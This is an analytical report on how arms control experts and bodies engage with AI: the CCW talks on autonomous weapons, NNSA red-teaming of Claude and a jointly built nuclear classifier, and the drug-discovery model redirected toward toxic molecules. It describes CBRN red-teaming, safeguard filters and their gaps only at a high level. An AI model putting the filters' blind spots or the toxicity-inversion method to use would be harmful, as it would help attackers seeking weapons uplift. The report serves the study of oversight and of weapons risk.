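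The Federation of American Scientists has worked more directly with its funder, the Future of Life Institute. The two held a roundtable on AI and biology in June 2025, and the Federation published the findings in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The speakers listed for the Federation's *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* include two Republican members of Congress, the Federation's associate director for global risk, and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who also moderated a panel at Asilomar. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency and now a senior fellow at the AI governance organisation GovAI, spoke at both events. A fairly small group of people seems to be doing much of this work.

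The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has changed its coverage more than its staff. Its November 2025 evening on AI featured Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who sits on the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors. But it still recruits prominent nuclear experts. In *Jill Hruby joins the Science and Security Board*, the Bulletin announced that Hruby, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency from 2021 to 2025, would help set the Doomsday Clock.

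The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, has mainly supplied people and worked with other institutes. Its director, Andrew Reddie, spoke at Asilomar. NTI's *Annmarie Le* describes a Berkeley graduate who worked on nuclear nonproliferation as an apprentice at the lab and then interned with the FutureSafe team. One intern and one joint conference show that the institutes are connected, but not how the lab's own staffing or funding has changed.

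The Alva Myrdal Centre ran the two-day research sprint in Uppsala, with about 60 participants. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used records of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and proposed a new international AI inspectorate. They set aside the question of whether the United States and China would agree to one. The sprint probably cost little, since the database holding those records already existed. The published description of the participants mentions no AI engineers, whereas people from the companies were at Asilomar and could object.

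### Are they following the money?

An institute that starts working on AI just as nuclear grants become scarce may have done so for the funding, and its nuclear work may be suffering as a result.

Some of the institutes had financial reasons to look for new supporters. NTI spent about $6.4 million more than it took in during 2024, according to the nonprofit data site Impala, though it still had net assets of $76.4 million. Middlebury, the college that owns the James Martin Center and the graduate school it belongs to, voted in August 2025 to close the school's in-person programmes and has since agreed to sell the campus. It said it would keep the centers that are "self-sustaining", including the James Martin Center, which will presumably have to find its own money.

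The topics also closely match the grants. The Arms Control Association has Carnegie money for work on AI in nuclear operations, and Kimball writes about that subject. The Federation of American Scientists has money from the Future of Life Institute for work on AI and global risk, and held its biology roundtable with the same funder. This doesn't prove that funders chose the topics, since institutes apply for money to do what they already want to do. But the Future of Life Institute was also a partner in the Federation's work, so its influence there is harder to rule out.

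The Asilomar conference fits the suspicion less well, because its donor was an individual, the Middlebury graduate George C. Lee II, rather than an AI company or a foundation. A George Lee of Goldman Sachs, probably the same man, spoke on one of the panels. The Bulletin's evening on AI raised more than $235,000 for the magazine's journalism and programmes in general, so the event may even have helped to pay for nuclear coverage.

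The institutes' output shows little sign that they neglected nuclear work. In 2025 NTI held workshops with Indian, Pakistani and Chinese experts on preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear launches. It also helped win a unanimous resolution in Nevada's legislature against resuming explosive nuclear testing. The Bulletin's most-read article of the year, about the Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow, had over 431,000 page views. Both institutes were describing their own successes to donors, and neither record shows what staff would have done with the time they spent on AI. Still, the amount of nuclear work they reported suggests that neither had abandoned it.

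The institutes also have fairly good reasons of their own, which would hold even without grants. NTI's *Reducing AIxBio Risks* argues that technology is outpacing "state-centric frameworks" built for fewer actors and slower change. If a company can release a model that makes a pathogen easier to design, an institute that works on biological weapons can hardly ignore it. The same goes for AI in nuclear command.

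These arguments give a nuclear institute less reason to work on frontier models in general. Expertise in warheads or enrichment doesn't help anyone judge whether a model will obey its developers, and AI researchers already study that full time. Most of these institutes have kept their AI work close to weapons, so the charge that they have drifted from their mission is weak for now. It would be stronger against an institute that used its nuclear reputation to make claims about AI risks it had no special knowledge of.

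## Diplomats and disarmament offices with AI portfolios

The institutes chose to work on AI, but most of the diplomats who now handle it had less say in the matter. Their governments treated military AI as another kind of weapon and assigned it to the offices that already dealt with weapons.

The first subject to arrive this way was autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold expert meetings on these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 1980 convention restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and incendiary bombs, through separate protocols. It has 128 members, including the United States, Russia and China, but no inspectors.

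The diplomats at these talks often cover other weapons too. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the talks from 2024 to 2026, was also the Dutch ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament (Le Poidevin, 2026). That is the Geneva body where states negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### How the expert group works

After three rounds of informal meetings, the CCW's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. Its members are governments, which bring lawyers, military officers and technologists. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups can attend as observers.

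According to the United Nations (2025), the group's task for 2024 to 2026 was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An element is a draft paragraph that could go into an agreement, and an instrument can be anything from a treaty to a political statement. In den Bosch called this "a carefully crafted formula", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same text as governments that didn't.

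The group had only 30 days of formal meetings in three years. At a meeting in September 2026, In den Bosch described the method, according to the United Nations' machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He merged the governments' proposals into a single "rolling text", which the group worked through for two and a half years. He circulated a first draft of the final report on 7 July 2026 and a revised draft at the last session, where he took delegations through the conclusions (United Nations, 2026).

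Consensus means that nobody objects when the chair proposes to adopt a text. A government can let a text pass without liking it, but any one of the 128 can block it. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Governments therefore have good reason to save their demands for the final hours, when everyone else has years of work to lose. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

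### Defining the weapon

The definition was probably the hardest part to draft. The December 2025 version defined an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. On the last day, 4 September 2026, delegations were still asking what the definition covered, so In den Bosch read his understanding of it into the record, according to the United Nations transcript of that session.

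The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The group considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. Under such a definition, a government could have exempted a weapon by calling autonomous attack a secondary function.

He also distinguished systems by who chooses the targets. If the people planning an attack have picked a particular enemy formation, a system that attacks only that formation can fall outside the definition, but a system that is given a category, such as tanks, and selects which ones to hit stays within it.

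Diplomats have negotiated weapons definitions for decades, but those in the INF Treaty could rely on physical measurements. A definition that depends on who chose the target would be much harder to check. An inspector might learn from a drone's software what the drone can do, but would need to see the crew's orders to find out who chose its target.

Turkey joined the consensus on the text and then put its own interpretation on the record. It took the word "must" throughout the text to restate duties that each state already had. It also said that human control did not mean constant, direct control, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

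In den Bosch suspended the meeting and recommended that they "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a conference finish on its official last day. He later gave the date of adoption as 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

### What consensus cost

The agreed elements include the definition, a statement that humanitarian law applies, a requirement for human control and judgment, and ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result". Austria said the result fell well below its expectations but called the common understanding "no minor feat".

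During negotiations, the text lost its references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening provisions that had wide support. The United States also wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment over a weapon, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

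The loss of design and development from the text probably matters most for AI, because developers settle much of a system's behaviour before any commander uses it. A rule that applies only on the battlefield comes too late to change that. In den Bosch said that the text still has measures for various stages of a weapon's life, so the loss is only partial.

The elements then went to the CCW's review conference in November 2026, which had to decide whether to start negotiating. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed that it should. On the first day, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, join the debate. This blocked the agenda, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported. Delegates spent much of the week meeting in private, and the talks ran past their Friday deadline.

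A draft from the last night of the talks proposed negotiations towards a protocol that would mostly codify existing humanitarian law, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. The final decision used weaker wording, with members agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported. The expert group will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

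The ICRC and campaign groups had wanted binding rules within a year, while the United States had proposed a non-binding instrument after five. The two-year deadline is closer to the campaigners' timetable, but the United States conceded nothing on legal force, since it can still object to a binding protocol in 2028.

Consensus also makes it hard to tell who is blocking a decision, because when one government objects in public, others that agree with it can stay quiet. One diplomat told AFP that only a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia.

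### Would voting have worked better?

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 CCW members, more than half of the CCW's membership. Support had risen from over 40 states to over 70 in a single week in March, after a group of African states joined, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026). In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted in favor of negotiations. Five voted against, including the United States and Russia, and nine abstained, including China.

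This coalition-building was effective and would very likely have led to a negotiation under majority voting, but because decisions required consensus, it produced only a deadline and agreement on one verb.

The CCW has failed this way before. In 2006, after five years of work, its members could not agree on a protocol on anti-vehicle mines, a failure Austria's delegate complained about in the United Nations record. Talks on cluster munitions began outside the convention the following year. Wan and colleagues attribute the success of those talks to four changes: the states shared a goal before they started, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes, and included civil society. They count 111 signatories to the resulting treaty.

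The convention has also had successes, including a 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which no army had yet deployed widely. But no major power thought it needed those lasers, and several clearly think they need autonomous weapons. In September Russia told the other members that it saw big advantages in autonomous weapons and no convincing arguments for new restrictions.

Military AI is also discussed in forums where no country has a veto, which offer a rough test of how much the consensus rule is to blame. The US State Department's arms control bureau led work on the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the department launched in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to review weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These promises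 are voluntary, and nobody checks whether governments keep them. More than 50 governments have endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China have not.

The first version of the declaration also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was its most specific commitment on nuclear weapons, but the State Department dropped it from the revised text in November 2023, even though no state had a veto.

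The department announced the declaration in The Hague, at the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain. The Netherlands and South Korea started this series of summits, and governments choose whether to endorse each final document. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague. A similar number backed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome, and the United States and China did not.

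Support from the strongest military powers therefore fell in a forum where no country had a veto. The consensus rule slowed the CCW's work and led it to drop some good paragraphs, but the main obstacle is that the countries building these weapons don't want limits on them. A treaty outside the CCW could still be worth having, because it would bind its members and might embarrass the countries that don't join. Its drafters could also start from a definition that the United States and Russia have already declined to block, although both could say they accepted it only for discussion.

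### The UN offices and two tests

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) supports these talks with staff and advice. Its head, Izumi Nakamitsu, can urge governments to act but has no vote. The office also keeps diplomats in New York informed about the work in Geneva. At one briefing by In den Bosch, several delegates repeated a joint call by the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president for a treaty by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. In November Nakamitsu called the two-year mandate a "significant achievement", but there was still no treaty. She was also disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how members were carrying out the existing convention.

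The research institute UNIDIR publishes background work, such as a 2025 briefing note for states on military AI, but does not negotiate. This work is most useful to small delegations, where one diplomat may cover nuclear weapons, mines and AI in the same week.

The UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to every UN member, also took up new technology. In 2025 its working group on the subject held seven informal meetings and heard from experts, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Session, Disarmament Commission Approves by Consensus Draft Reports to General Assembly* (2025). The commission works by consensus and can only make recommendations. Close attention to wording is a skill in this profession, but delegates can apply it to very small details. Before the commission adopted its report, for example, Russia successfully asked for the Holy See to be listed before the League of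 Arab States in one paragraph.

In 2026 two older weapons treaties had to deal with AI, with very different results.

The first was the Chemical Weapons Convention. A temporary working group on AI under the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board issued its report in March. The board's members are scientists who serve as individuals, so no government has to approve what they write. Shaw and colleagues cite the report in arguing that AI could help people judge whether states are complying, without replacing human judgment. They suggest, for example, that inspectors could study a detailed computer model of a plant before visiting, so that they arrive with better questions.

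The second was the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its review conference, which works by consensus, met in New York in April and May and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Negotiators deleted the disputed language on AI, which is a normal way to save a text, but the members still didn't reach agreement.

It would be wrong to blame AI for that failure, since Shaw and colleagues don't identify who wanted the language out, and nuclear-armed states and their critics had many older disputes. The comparison with the OPCW is also a little unfair, because a scientific report doesn't commit anyone to anything. Still, the comparison suggests a practical order of work, in which experts first settle what AI can do and governments later argue about what to promise. The CCW has tried to do both at once, with the same delegates.

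### Gill and the civilian side of AI

Amandeep Singh Gill is probably the clearest case of a disarmament diplomat who changed fields. He was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament from 2016 to 2018, and his doctorate was on how governments learn about nuclear issues in multilateral forums. He also chaired the CCW expert group in its first two years.

In 2018, under Gill, the group adopted ten principles on autonomous weapons. Szułdrzyński reported one of them to Polish readers that year in *Etyka, rozum, zabójcze drony i roboty*, that responsibility for using lethal weapons must never rest with machines alone. Gill said the governments fell into three camps, which wanted a ban, some regulation, or no limits. Much the same camps were still arguing in Geneva eight years later.

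Gill had left by then. He helped run the secretariat of a UN panel on digital cooperation, led a Geneva project on AI in health, and became the secretary-general's envoy on technology in June 2022. His office then supported a UN advisory body on AI that dealt with civilian uses. In its 2024 final report, the body discussed an agency with powers like the IAEA's but recommended lighter steps first, including an international scientific panel. The body had nearly 40 members, so its caution can't be attributed to Gill, but his career in disarmament evidently did not lead him to insist on inspectors.

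The skills he took with him were mostly diplomatic. A chair has to find wording that rivals can accept and persuade small states that a technical subject concerns them, and neither task requires knowing how a warhead or a neural network works. This skill has a drawback for arms control, because wording that each side can interpret in its own way keeps talks going but gives an inspector nothing definite to check.

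His move was also unusual because most disarmament officials have stayed out of civilian frontier AI. That work went largely to technology ministries and to a separate series of summits, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Britain's science and technology department organised the first, and India's electronics and information technology ministry organised the most recent. Shaw and colleagues worry that nuclear and biological arms control can be overlooked in meetings this broad.

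The division has become harder to defend because one company's model can now help write software, plan a cyberattack and sort military intelligence. It made sense when autonomous weapons and chatbots looked like separate technologies. The CCW's members can discuss what a weapon may do with a target, but they have no say over how a company trains or releases the model inside the weapon. Some members want to keep that limit. Turkey said in its September statement that nothing in the text should require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology.

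## Nuclear and chemical weapons specialists in AI testing

Unlike the CCW's diplomats, some weapons specialists have a small say in what AI companies release, because they judge whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon. AI researchers can't easily judge this alone. They may be alarmed by information that is already in chemistry textbooks, or overlook a dull detail that would solve a problem for an attacker.

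### How the testing works

Testers begin with a threat scenario, which sets out who the attacker is and what they have and lack. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2026) describes three levels of attacker. The lowest level is ordinary people with no training and only consumer goods. The middle level is small, committed groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The highest level is states, which can recruit experts and spend years on a project.

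The attacker's level matters because an answer that would greatly improve an amateur's chances of making a weapon might be useless to a state. Marc-Michael Blum, a chemist who used to head the OPCW's laboratory, wrote in a 2025 compendium from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium that terrorists would mostly want a model to guide them through known methods, while a state might want new agents or ways around export controls.

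Specialists then write the questions. Blunt requests for a weapon are easy to write but also easy for a model to refuse. Blum gives the harder example of a farmer who asks how to spray less pesticide to greater effect, a question that someone planning an attack could also ask. The questions also have to cover more than production. The Islamic State made sulfur mustard, but Blum notes that it never used it with much success.

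Next, experts grade the answers. They judge whether each answer is correct, complete enough to act on, and relevant to a point where real projects get stuck. A fluent but wrong answer could even set an attacker back.

Experts' grades of a model's answers mean little without a comparison with public sources, because a model that only repeats published information adds almost no danger. Testers can measure the difference by giving two groups the same task, one with a search engine and the other with a search engine and the model, and having experts grade both sets of work. Blum cited 2024 studies by OpenAI and the RAND Corporation on whether models could help with biological attacks, but he knew of no public study on chemical weapons. OpenAI said it concentrated on biology because the barriers to entry were lowest there, a claim Blum called "highly debateable and probably wrong".

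If the model does help, the company needs a safeguard. Anthropic has described using filters that block dangerous uses in real time and more powerful ones that later look for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's protections). It also exempts some users from the filters. Another option is to remove sensitive chemical data before training, though *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* acknowledges that a state might rebuild the data for itself.

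These methods were still immature when the companies began to rely on them. In December 2024 the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC 2024) told the US AI Safety Institute that ways to evaluate chemical and biological models were "not yet well-established". A month later Blum wrote that red teaming for CBRN weapons was in its infancy. Companies have since released several generations of models, so both judgments may be out of date.

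### How the NNSA and Anthropic built a filter

Nuclear weapons are a special case because much of the knowledge needed to grade a model's answers is secret. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment it exists, so a company without cleared staff can't check whether its model answered a sensitive question correctly. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US arsenal, has people who can.

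Anthropic therefore took its model to the agency. NNSA experts began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet later that year. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. After a year of this, the two sides started building a filter. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

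1. The NNSA used what it had learned from red teaming to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators". These are signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.
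3. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some harmless. Artificial prompts meant that the company didn't have to hand over its users' conversations.
4. The NNSA checked whether the filter's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic revised the filter and the two sides repeated the cycle.

In the published test, the filter caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct, and every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. The headline figure of 96 percent, which Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also gave, therefore does not mean a false-alarm rate of 4 percent, though it is easy to misread that way.

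The three figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful. Anthropic used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If the total was close to 300, the filter missed about 11 of roughly 220 harmful prompts and passed about 80 harmless ones.

Eighty harmless conversations are a small sample for claiming that the filter raises no false alarms. A filter that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none of the 80. The test also had a far larger share of harmful conversations than real use, where almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. If 100,000 nuclear conversations included 20 harmful ones, and the filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would catch about 19 of the harmful conversations and flag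 about 1,000 harmless ones.

Anthropic ran the filter on a portion of Claude's real traffic, and it flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic's account gives no detection or false-alarm rate for real traffic.

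### Is the filter worth having?

One objection is that a government doesn't need a chatbot to build a bomb. A WIRED article, republished by Briefly as *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, points out that the basic science is 80 years old and that North Korea built its weapons without AI. The best reply is Shaw and colleagues' point about bottlenecks in advanced programmes. But a state with such a programme could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, without Anthropic's filter.

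The results of red teaming Claude are also hard to interpret. If the model wasn't trained on classified material, it may have done well only because it had no classified information to reveal. But a capable model might combine public facts into something sensitive, and only people with clearance could recognise that it had. The filter has an advantage here because it classifies the conversation, so it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. However, its indicators came from testing models released in 2024, and newer models may be misused in different ways.

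An outsider could also learn from the list what the US government considers sensitive, so the NNSA wrote it at a level it could share. That probably meant leaving out some of the most telling signs, so the filter may be weakest on the questions that come closest to real secrets.

Anthropic also said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar filters with the NNSA. Adoption is voluntary. A determined user blocked by one chatbot will probably try another, so the filter's value depends a lot on how many companies adopt one. It looks like a sensible, low-effort precaution against a fairly narrow danger.

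### The drug company and the Swiss laboratory

The best-known chemical case began with an invitation from arms control specialists. Spiez Laboratory is the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Since 2014 it has helped run a conference where scientists, companies and officials discuss research that might affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, explain that the organisers choose speakers because their research might have this effect.

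Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, was invited to the 2021 conference to talk about how someone could misuse its technology. In the paper that followed, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the company's chief executive, Ekins, and his co-authors admit that the thought "had never previously struck us".

The company's software designs potential medicines and normally penalizes molecules it predicts will be toxic. For the experiment, the staff made it reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the threshold the staff had set. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as many new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity than any publicly known agent.

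Two company scientists published the result in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, who contributed in a personal capacity. According to Ekins, the laboratory reviewed and approved the paper before submission. The authors left out some details, and the editor and reviewers removed more.

The paper quickly got officials' attention. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the company briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Ekins also lists a talk to the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate chemical and biological export controls, and a phone call from the FBI. In later slides, he asked whether the work should have been done.

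### What the 40,000 molecules did not show

Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules, so their toxicity was only a prediction. Other scientists can't check it because the researchers withheld the list for security reasons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) states the finding more narrowly, saying that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a tool built for medicine. That is a real hazard whether or not these molecules are poisonous.

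Turning a toxic molecule into a weapon also requires finding a way to make it, keep it stable and deliver it. Blum describes a 2018 German case in which a man with no laboratory experience made a small amount of the poison ricin with online help, but it is doubtful that much of it would have survived the attack he planned. Brackmann, Invernizzi and colleagues add that making traditional agents by known methods would be easier than working out how to make a new one. A new agent would still be illegal, since the Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon.

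The investor Vijay Pande dismissed the study, saying that it is quite easy for molecules to be toxic. Blum replies that former chemical weapons states stockpiled fewer than ten agents in significant quantities, which suggests that designing an effective one may be as hard as designing a drug. This is a good answer to Pande, but it also makes the experiment less frightening, because most candidate drugs never become medicines and there is little reason to expect candidate weapons to succeed more often.

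The Future of Life Institute goes beyond the evidence when it uses the experiment to argue that AI, combined with general-purpose chatbots, has substantially lowered the expertise needed to develop chemical weapons. Specialists ran the experiment using software they had built, so it does not show how far an amateur would have got.

The OPCW's working group on AI took a middle position in its March 2026 report. It cited the experiment as a sign that such tools could reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous chemicals. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that companies selling chemical design software could check who their users are, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release. The group also wants the OPCW to list signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries or anonymous access for sensitive work.

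That resembles the NNSA's list of indicators, but the OPCW would have to write it with 193 member states and has no power over software companies. The group recommended that the OPCW keep a list of vendors and try to raise their awareness. It also recommended exploring AI tools that map chemicals related to known agents, including production routes that avoid the substances governments control. Inspectors could use these tools to find gaps in the treaty's lists, but the OPCW would then have to protect dangerous data of its own.

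### Who the companies have appointed

Anthropic has the most visible connections to the nuclear field. In August 2025 it named two former heads of the NNSA to its new National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council (Anthropic, 2025). Lisa Gordon-Hagerty ran the agency in the first Trump administration, and Jill Hruby ran it under President Biden. Hruby had also directed Sandia National Laboratories and worked on nonproliferation and arms control, and she has since joined the Bulletin's Science and Security Board. The council's other members include former senators and defence and intelligence officials.

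The council's members are outside advisers, and their stated work does not include grading Claude's answers. The council's purpose is to help the United States and its close allies maintain "enduring technological advantages", including by finding uses for AI in cyber security and intelligence, which is closer to competing with rivals than to negotiating limits with them.

Marina Favaro is a clearer example of an arms control researcher who changed fields. She studied arms control and new technology at a peace research institute in Hamburg before joining Anthropic, where she works on national security policy. In January 2026, Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a jurist and former California Supreme Court judge, to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. He co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation, so he knows the policy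 debate, but he isn't a weapons specialist.

Fewer equivalents are known at other companies. OpenAI has Richard Johnson, the former Pentagon official who spoke at Asilomar. The best-documented link at Google DeepMind is Michael Kuiper, who instead brought knowledge of AI to chemical weapons specialists. He gave the OPCW's working group a briefing on large language models, according to OPCW (2025), and OPCW (2026) lists him as the leader of one of the group's four subgroups.

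The American and British state testing institutes have tested Anthropic's models for biological, cyber and AI research abilities, while the NNSA handled the nuclear tests. It is hard to tell from this how many former weapons specialists the institutes employ. Companies and institutes may also use contractors or cleared staff whose names they don't publish, so a count of public appointments would probably miss many of the graders.

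### Secrecy and conflicts of interest

Inspectors under the INF Treaty reported to a government that had a strong reason to look for cheating, whereas in the NNSA project Anthropic published the results for its own filter. The agency's involvement makes the figures more credible, because its experts checked the labels and had no obvious reason to want a filter that misses dangerous questions. But outsiders can't repeat the test, because they can't see the indicators or the test prompts.

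The government is also a customer. When Anthropic announced its council, it had a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department and was providing Claude to 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the NNSA's weapons laboratories. An agency whose scientists use a product may be reluctant to report that it is dangerous, or it may test the product harder because its own secrets are at risk.

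Hruby led the NNSA when it began testing Claude in April 2024, and she became an adviser to Anthropic the same year she left the agency. There is no evidence that this affected the tests. Still, officials who expect to work for AI companies have a reason to stay on good terms with them, and because the test details are secret, the public is unlikely to notice if they do. Gordon-Hagerty left government well before the testing began, so this concern doesn't apply to her.

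The OPCW's group was more independent in some ways. Its 15 members came from 14 countries, and it published its reasoning for anyone to criticise. But it based its report on presentations and published research, whereas the NNSA spent a year questioning the model. Nuclear testing might work better if cleared experts from a body that doesn't use the company's products wrote their own prompts and published only the error rates. This would give outsiders a result that didn't come from the company, without revealing weapons information.

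## What decides whether an arms control method works for AI

The NNSA could test Claude because Anthropic invited it to. But under an AI treaty, governments would have to check what happens in a rival's data centres, where methods that worked on missiles might fail. Political scientists have two theories about why states manage to limit some weapons and not others, and both apply to AI.

### Two variables

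Nearly every weapon has a related civilian technology, so the label "dual-use" can't explain why some arms control agreements succeed. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) splits the concept into two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions develop along different paths, how people deploy them, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship is highly distinguishable because merchant ships don't carry heavy guns and armour.

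Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It is higher when the technology has more uses and when each additional use costs less. Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian integration separately.

When distinguishability is low, inspectors need to see more. When integration is high, whatever they see is more likely to reveal something unrelated to the agreement. This gives four combinations:

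- **Easy to distinguish, little integrated.** The technology itself puts few obstacles in the way of an agreement.
- **Hard to distinguish, little integrated.** Inspections have to be intrusive, but states can usually tolerate them.
- **Easy to distinguish, widely integrated.** States restrict inspections or rely on satellites and spies.
- **Hard to distinguish, widely integrated.** Inspectors need to see a lot, and states can't afford to show it. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone".

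They tested the theory on 24 military technologies, and some moved between categories over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos and space rockets had become larger and visibly different, so the two countries could agree on limits without inspectors.

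By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and from the 1970s militaries and businesses came to depend on satellites.

### A warhead, a chemical plant and a data centre

Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology by the capacity to make fissile material, so a finished warhead has no rating of its own. They also leave out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only support weapons, which excludes most of AI. Their criteria still suggest fairly clear positions:

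| | Distinguishability | Military integration | Civilian integration | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead | High | Low | None | Few dual-use obstacles |
| Chemical plant | Low | Low | High | Intrusive inspections, with protection for trade secrets |
| AI data centre | Low | High | High | Dead zone |

A warhead has no civilian version, but its design is secret. A chemical plant could use similar equipment to make pesticide or a nerve agent, but armies have few uses for chemical weapons, so inspecting the plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces.

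A data centre does badly on every criterion. Military and civilian models can use the same chips, training methods and buildings, and switching between them can be as quick as loading a different program. One site might also serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency.

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect the signs of military use to lie deep in a system's code, which states won't show because doing so could expose other weapons and commercial products. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is even more pessimistic. It ranks AI below nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight measures of how easy a technology is to control, and calls it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while allowing civilian AI. It rates AI as unobservable because it is software, but the chips that train large models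 are easy to observe.

There are two reasons to doubt that arms control for AI is hopeless. The first is that Vaynman and Volpe's two variables can't explain one of their own results. They rate both chemical technology and modern biological technology as hard to separate into military and civilian uses, little used by armies and common in industry. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. Some other factor must have made the difference, and it might matter for AI too.

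The second is that an agreement doesn't have to separate military from civilian use. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Cheating would have been easier to spot, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A cap on all very large training runs would work the same way. It would cost much less than a ban on vehicles, because work on smaller models could continue, but it would still restrict civilian work that many governments want.

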